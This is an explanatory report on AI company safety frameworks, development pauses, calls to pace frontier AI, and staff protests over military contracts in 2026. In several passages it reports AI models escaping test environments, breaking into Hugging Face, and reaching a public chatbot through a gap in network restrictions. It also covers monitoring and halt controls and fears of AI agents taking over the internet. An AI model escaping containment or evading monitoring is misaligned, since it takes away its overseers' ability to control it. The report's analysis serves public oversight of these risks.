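Safety frameworks are an attempt by companies to decide in advance which test results should delay a model, which would leave directors less to argue about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists nine companies whose frameworks set capability thresholds, or levels of skill at something dangerous, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

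### From a test result to a delay

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because the model could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on which safeguards are enough.

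All of this depends on judgement. A model that fails a test might have passed with better tools or instructions, and "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. The company can also rewrite the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's carelessness could lower OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more careful than that competitor.

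### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the precautions each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet those requirements in time. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe.

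In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around particular model abilities, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards. They could also propose changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rewrite also widened the exception. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then publicly acknowledge the risk from AI and press the US government to act.

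The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered threats from the most sophisticated insiders.

The third version, in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are in the second category. On its own, it promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, but it can miss those goals without having to stop. According to Time magazine, it still promises to delay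 development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that testers still struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

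The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and made the promise anyway. By 2026 its models were much closer to the abilities that would have made the promise hard to keep. The new condition is also unlikely to apply often, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and each can believe that another is ahead.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed the dropped promise among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which Mowshowitz recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included the delayed release of Mythos, a powerful model, support for a Californian safety law and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepted that these choices had cost it a good deal. They are evidence that Anthropic will give up money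 for safety. But Anthropic made each choice when the occasion arose, and the 2023 promise was meant to commit it in advance.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding rules on how the company uses its own models internally. OpenAI has two documents too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the practices the law addresses, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. These extra promises are therefore probably the easiest to drop.

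### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. The researchers graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, which included outside security testing and labels for AI-generated content. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

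A company that scored zero here had published nothing that earned a point. It may still have had good security, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But the low scores are still a fair criticism, because a promise that nobody can check does little to restrain a company. OpenAI's high score does not reflect its failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised before closing the team, because that promise was not on the White House list.

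The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, publishes safety grades for AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D-. In the category covering plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, no company scored above a D.

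These grades depend more on opinion than Wang's percentages do, and the institute has a position in the debate. However, a company can lose marks on the index for having no plan, while it can do well on a score based on promises by promising only what is easy.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In 2026, models from several developers got out of their test environments and into outside systems. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work twice. These pauses are the best available test of whether a leading developer will restrain itself.

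On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra had to wait for better isolation from the internet. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms was false, they were to pause the activity.

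OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, so it acted as though the model had crossed it, which is how a framework should work. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new rules could well be stricter, since OpenAI was adding safeguards at the time, but no outsider had to approve them.

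Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause because the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause was a real effort and that more researchers would have left without it. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported.

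The September pause was a harder test because it followed a failure of the improved controls. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Before resuming, it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further attempts by its own testers to break the system. It decided never to resume training the model involved. On 28 September it stopped the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

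OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It had kept some connections after the summer's incidents for purposes such as logging, but its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

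OpenAI took these costly measures without a legal order, but the August pause ended before the company had found all the gaps. After the September pause, METR and Redwood Research, both outside testers, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they announced on 23 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both pauses also dealt mainly with problems that engineers could work on directly, such as a hole in a network. A model whose aims its makers could not correct would require a much longer halt, with no obvious end date.

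### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a joint statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website soon listed 1,171 signatories. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wanted a way to slow down later, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

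Many signatories were senior managers, including Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman did not sign, although OpenAI endorsed the statement. In an interview published the same day, he said the industry might have to slow down, but in a way that did not feel like regulatory capture or collusion, according to The Standard. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

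The statement's request was modest for people with so much authority. It contains no threshold, no deadline and no promise about what the signatories' own companies would do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Still, asking for the tools was sensible, because a company will not trust an agreement to slow down unless it can check that its competitors are complying.

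### Amodei's plan and his competitors' replies

Amodei went further on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

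He wrote that he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Amodei did not think companies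 had to take the steps strictly in order, and did not want them to stop training models.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access. They would have desks, badges and company laptops (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026) and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Evaluators with this access can see models in training but cannot stop a launch. Google's council and Axon's ethics board could never have seen a comparable product at that stage.

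Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded within hours. Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Altman had told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, according to The Irish Times. Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

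Musk's version would not address much of the danger. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released to the public, so delaying its release would not have prevented the attack. The others had endorsed a slowdown in principle, but the part about evaluators was the only one any of them had promised to carry out alone.

### Why companies don't stop alone

Most of the people involved give the same explanation as the two-lab example, that anyone who stops loses ground to those who continue. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, wrote that his former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full stop is that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI before democracies do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they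 had new investors to consider.

This explains why a company would not stop for a year, but it applies less well to a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers after it paused in August while Anthropic carried on. Companies seem able to keep their position after delays that are short compared with their lead, or short enough to make up. A longer pause, such as the year or two that Amodei thinks researchers need, is harder.

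A joint pause would solve that problem, but it might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright because the harm is so clear, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. A safety reason would then be unlikely to save the agreement.

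In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a society of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said the law did not let competitors decide that competition itself was unsafe.

Holland & Knight suggests that companies would be much safer legally if they funded safety research together and each chose its own timetable. An existing law partially protects joint research from antitrust liability. But companies already set their own timetables, so this approach would produce more safety research but would not slow anyone down. Amodei asked instead for government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on pace. A statute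 that imposed the same limit on every developer would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement, but it does not stop a single company from slowing down. There are also good reasons to be suspicious when large companies ask for permission to restrain competition together. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says the plan would create a cartel, the same charge Marc Andreessen made against AI regulation in 2023, and adds that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is getting $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

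The complaint about the evaluators is fair. An evaluator with a billion-dollar contract has a lot to lose from a harsh report, even if it is free to publish whatever it likes. Officials could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators themselves. They could also reduce the risk of a cartel by sitting in on the companies' talks and publishing any agreements.

### The slowing that followed

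On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

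Axios reported what employees believed, and outsiders cannot see the test results behind those beliefs. But these employees work with the models, and many own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. Their doubts about release therefore deserve more weight than a competitor's or a campaigner's.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law and announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than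 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but METR's findings make it look smaller. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then resumed at double speed, after another six weeks it would have made as much progress as in twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

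Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, and a year's delay might have had a very different effect. Still, if a company can announce a short delay without losing its investors, competitive pressure is a weaker excuse for refusing one.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence should become. Such a limit would require a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, and agreement from every developer able to exceed the limit. Amodei concluded that only a law could make the whole industry comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he thought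 that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate".

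## Staff protest over military and surveillance contracts

AI developers also make promises about what customers may do with their models. A red line is a use that a company says it will refuse, regardless of who the customer is or how profitable the work would be. The red lines that have caused the most conflict concern weapons and surveillance. Google set red lines on both after employees objected to a Pentagon contract, and removed them less than seven years later. The US government punished Anthropic for keeping its red lines.

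### Google's promise about weapons

In 2017 Google began supplying the Pentagon's Project Maven with software that picked out objects in drone video. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and had no offensive purpose, but many employees thought it would help the military choose targets. About 4,000 of them signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

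Google published its AI Principles a week later. In them, the company ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

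In February 2025 Google deleted the exclusions. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead the global competition over AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its harms.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 2026, describes Hassabis telling staff that nothing had changed about the principles (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026). Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Judging each project separately does let a company deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but employees and customers can no longer tell in advance what Google will refuse, as they could from the 2018 list.

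In late April 2026 reporters revealed that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of AI and technology companies. She added that Google still thought nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

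The contract doesn't bind the Pentagon to that view. According to Turner, it says only that the military "should not" use the models in those ways. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that Google and the other companies with such deals have no right to control or veto the government's decisions about how to use the models.

Google still turns down some military work. Turner notes that it apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But reviewers can assess only the uses they know about, and an agreement that covers every lawful purpose doesn't require the Pentagon to name any. Having joined a consortium of its competitors, Google could now also defend itself by saying that the others had agreed to much the same thing.

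### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed much military work, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

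That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

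Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems and that the government normally uses against companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the government would have to call the company a danger to national security to carry out the first and essential to national security to carry out the second.

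Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems.

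### Elected governments and suppliers

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. An officer under attack can't reasonably wait for a company's approval.

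Michael also told CNBC in November that most of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they are not allowed to use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview.

This is close to the legitimacy argument for government regulation, and people who accept that argument can't drop it just because they like the company's decision this time. A different chief executive might impose conditions on the army that those same people would find appalling.

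But the argument is a much better reason to change suppliers than to punish Anthropic. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and both sides agreed in court that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic also had no veto in practice. Its red lines were only contract terms, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

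The word "lawful" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the executive branch usually decides for itself whether a military operation is legal. Turner reminded his colleagues that the administration had considered it lawful to kill more than 150 people on boats off Venezuela.

Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was stronger than its position on surveillance. A manufacturer usually knows its product best, so warning a customer that the product can't safely do a job is ordinary technical advice. How far the state may go in analysing data about its own citizens is a political question, and a company has no special standing to answer it. Congress could answer it but has not, and until it does, someone unelected or self-interested will decide.

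Tech Policy Press's *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the company's terms, and that shareholders would resent an expensive red line. The worry about shareholders proved overstated because Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes when they took the company public. However, the founders can still change their minds, as they did about their promise to pause.

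### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was hostile.

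A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in that case, a 2018 act on supply chains, depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse a task the department considered necessary. The majority did not dispute Lin's ruling, because the law she applied requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act required one too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

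Part of the majority's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. Lin describes what appears to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That is weak evidence that a version built for the military would fail in battle. The ruling could also affect other developers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so an official who wanted to exclude another company could make a similar case.

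In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

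The punishment has not ruined Anthropic. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using its Mythos model, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Anthropic had plenty of other customers and a model that officials wanted, but a smaller developer that depended on military contracts could probably not have refused. Companies that watched the episode now know roughly what the consequences of refusing can be.

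### The deals that other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline and said the agreement protected the same red lines, but the contract's wording is weaker. In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where existing rules forbid it. The clause therefore adds little to those rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself.

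xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to comparable contracts, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Lawfare points out that many of these deals reportedly fall outside the standard rulebook for federal contracts. The limits on use, and the means of settling a dispute about them, are then whatever the two sides happened to negotiate. Outsiders can't judge whether a red line is enforceable without seeing the contract, and neither can most of the staff.

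### Letters, petitions and resignations

In April 2024 some Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google dismissed 28 employees, saying that protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, and kept the contract. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who said that management had ignored two later petitions with hundreds of signatures each.

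Staff tried less disruptive methods in 2026. At the end of February, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their employers to refuse contracts that would enable mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*).

Turner's campaign had begun a month earlier, over domestic surveillance and policing. Federal officers had shot dead at least two people in January, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition about those contracts, which it defended by saying the agencies were only using commercially available services. Turner doubted that even a hundred resignations would move Pichai, because a few hard-to-replace people lead most AI work. So he focused on one of them, Google's chief scientist, Jeff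 Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

About 250 staff at DeepMind and Google's research division signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with other employees of Google and OpenAI. The New York Times reported that the brief reminded some Pentagon officials of Maven and made them fear that Google might back out of a contract again. Their fear may have delayed the deal, and it is the clearest sign that any of the 2026 protests affected the negotiations.

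Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, since published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It would have banned the military from using Google's AI for targeting without human control and for profiling people indiscriminately, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would have examined government contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells to governments, would have had two seats, and members could not have reviewed their own deals.

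The review body could have delayed a contract by ten days at most, and its advice to Dean and Pichai would have been private. But any decision to override it would have had to appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. Google could have closed the body only by giving notice and revealing which findings were still unresolved. This would have made it harder to shut down quietly than Axon's ethics board, though executives could still have ignored its advice. It also would have depended heavily on the chief scientist, who could have filled it with allies if they had no interest in restraint.

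Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google could then have walked away, and that showing independence early might have persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to join it in a united position. That seems optimistic, since xAI was willing to sign and the Pentagon needed only one or two good suppliers.

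Days before the deal became public, over 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly. The employees argued that only a refusal could guarantee that Google's AI wasn't used in extremely harmful ways, because Google can't monitor a classified network. Turner signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far. Google made the deal anyway and, according to Turner, never announced it internally.

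Turner resigned. His account is the fullest available, but it is one man's view of colleagues who may have argued against the deal in private. He knew of only one other person who had left over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, who said management had "lost its moral compass". Dean had left by August, but has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

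Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly settling the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to the company's work for both the American and Israeli militaries. She had also come to doubt that general-purpose AI would benefit society at all.

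Her resignation did not achieve what she wanted, and the military contracts stayed in place. But she published her employment contract, which barred researchers from criticising DeepMind for life, and the company is now considering changing that clause in existing contracts. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), employees think the bad publicity also made managers more cautious about opposing a union.

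### The DeepMind union

Some of DeepMind's staff in London began organising after Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. In a Communication Workers Union ballot in the spring of 2026, 98% of the DeepMind employees who voted backed a bid for recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. The voters were existing union members, so the result is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed. The union and a larger one, Unite, wrote to Google in May and gave it ten working days to respond. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described the campaign as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI developer anywhere.

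According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the employees want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini but continue their other work.

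The right to refuse is probably the most achievable of these demands, because Google could grant it without cancelling a contract and usually have somebody else do the work. For the same reason, refusals would do little to restrain the company unless a large part of a team refused at once. An independent ethics body could be as weak as the earlier boards, but a union could at least get the body written into an agreement, so that Google could not dissolve it within a week.

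Talks about voluntary recognition failed. The union accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that rules on recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would be binding on Google. As of 1 December the vote had not taken place, but staff expected it soon.

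The unions need more yes votes than no votes. British law also used to require yes votes from at least 40% of all the workers concerned, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that condition. Steinhorn puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,200. If 600 of them voted, 301 yes votes would now be enough, compared with 480 under the old rule. Another new rule gives unions a way to enter workplaces and speak to staff. Days after it took effect, a third union, Prospect, reached an access agreement with Google, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

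Winning the ballot would not settle the dispute over military work. DeepMind's managers argue that a recognised union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Their legal case is good, because recognition imposed through the Central Arbitration Committee covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. British law also protects strikes over working conditions, but a strike over how a customer uses Gemini might not be protected. The union could still bargain for more, for instance by making concessions on pay in return for a right to refuse military projects. DeepMind, which has had no layoffs in years, is seriously worried about losing staff.

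### When protest works

*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag et al., 2022) examined 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and studied several successful campaigns closely. The collection shows how workers have won but not how often, because many petitions that managers ignore never become public. The Google cases are useful because the company faced similar staff demands in 2018 and 2026 and responded in opposite ways.

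The smaller number of protesters is part of the explanation. The Maven petition had about 4,000 signatures, while the main letter against the new deal had around a thousand by early May 2026, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. According to Fortune (2026), Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, so staff found it harder to reach one another. The dismissals over Nimbus probably discouraged others from joining.

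Google also had more to lose by giving in to its staff than it had over Maven. Maven was one small contract, reportedly worth about $9 million to Google, and the Pentagon did not retaliate when the company left. In 2026, refusing would have shut Google out of the military's main AI programme, and the government had blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier for refusing. Turner warned senior managers that Google's many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it gave the company further reasons to comply.

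Belfield's argument that AI staff are powerful because they are hard to replace still seems right, but they also have to be willing to leave. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them the same work. Employees who object to military AI, such as Turner, who left without another job, have few places to go because most of the leading developers have signed similar contracts. Anthropic is the obvious exception, but it still accepts most military uses.

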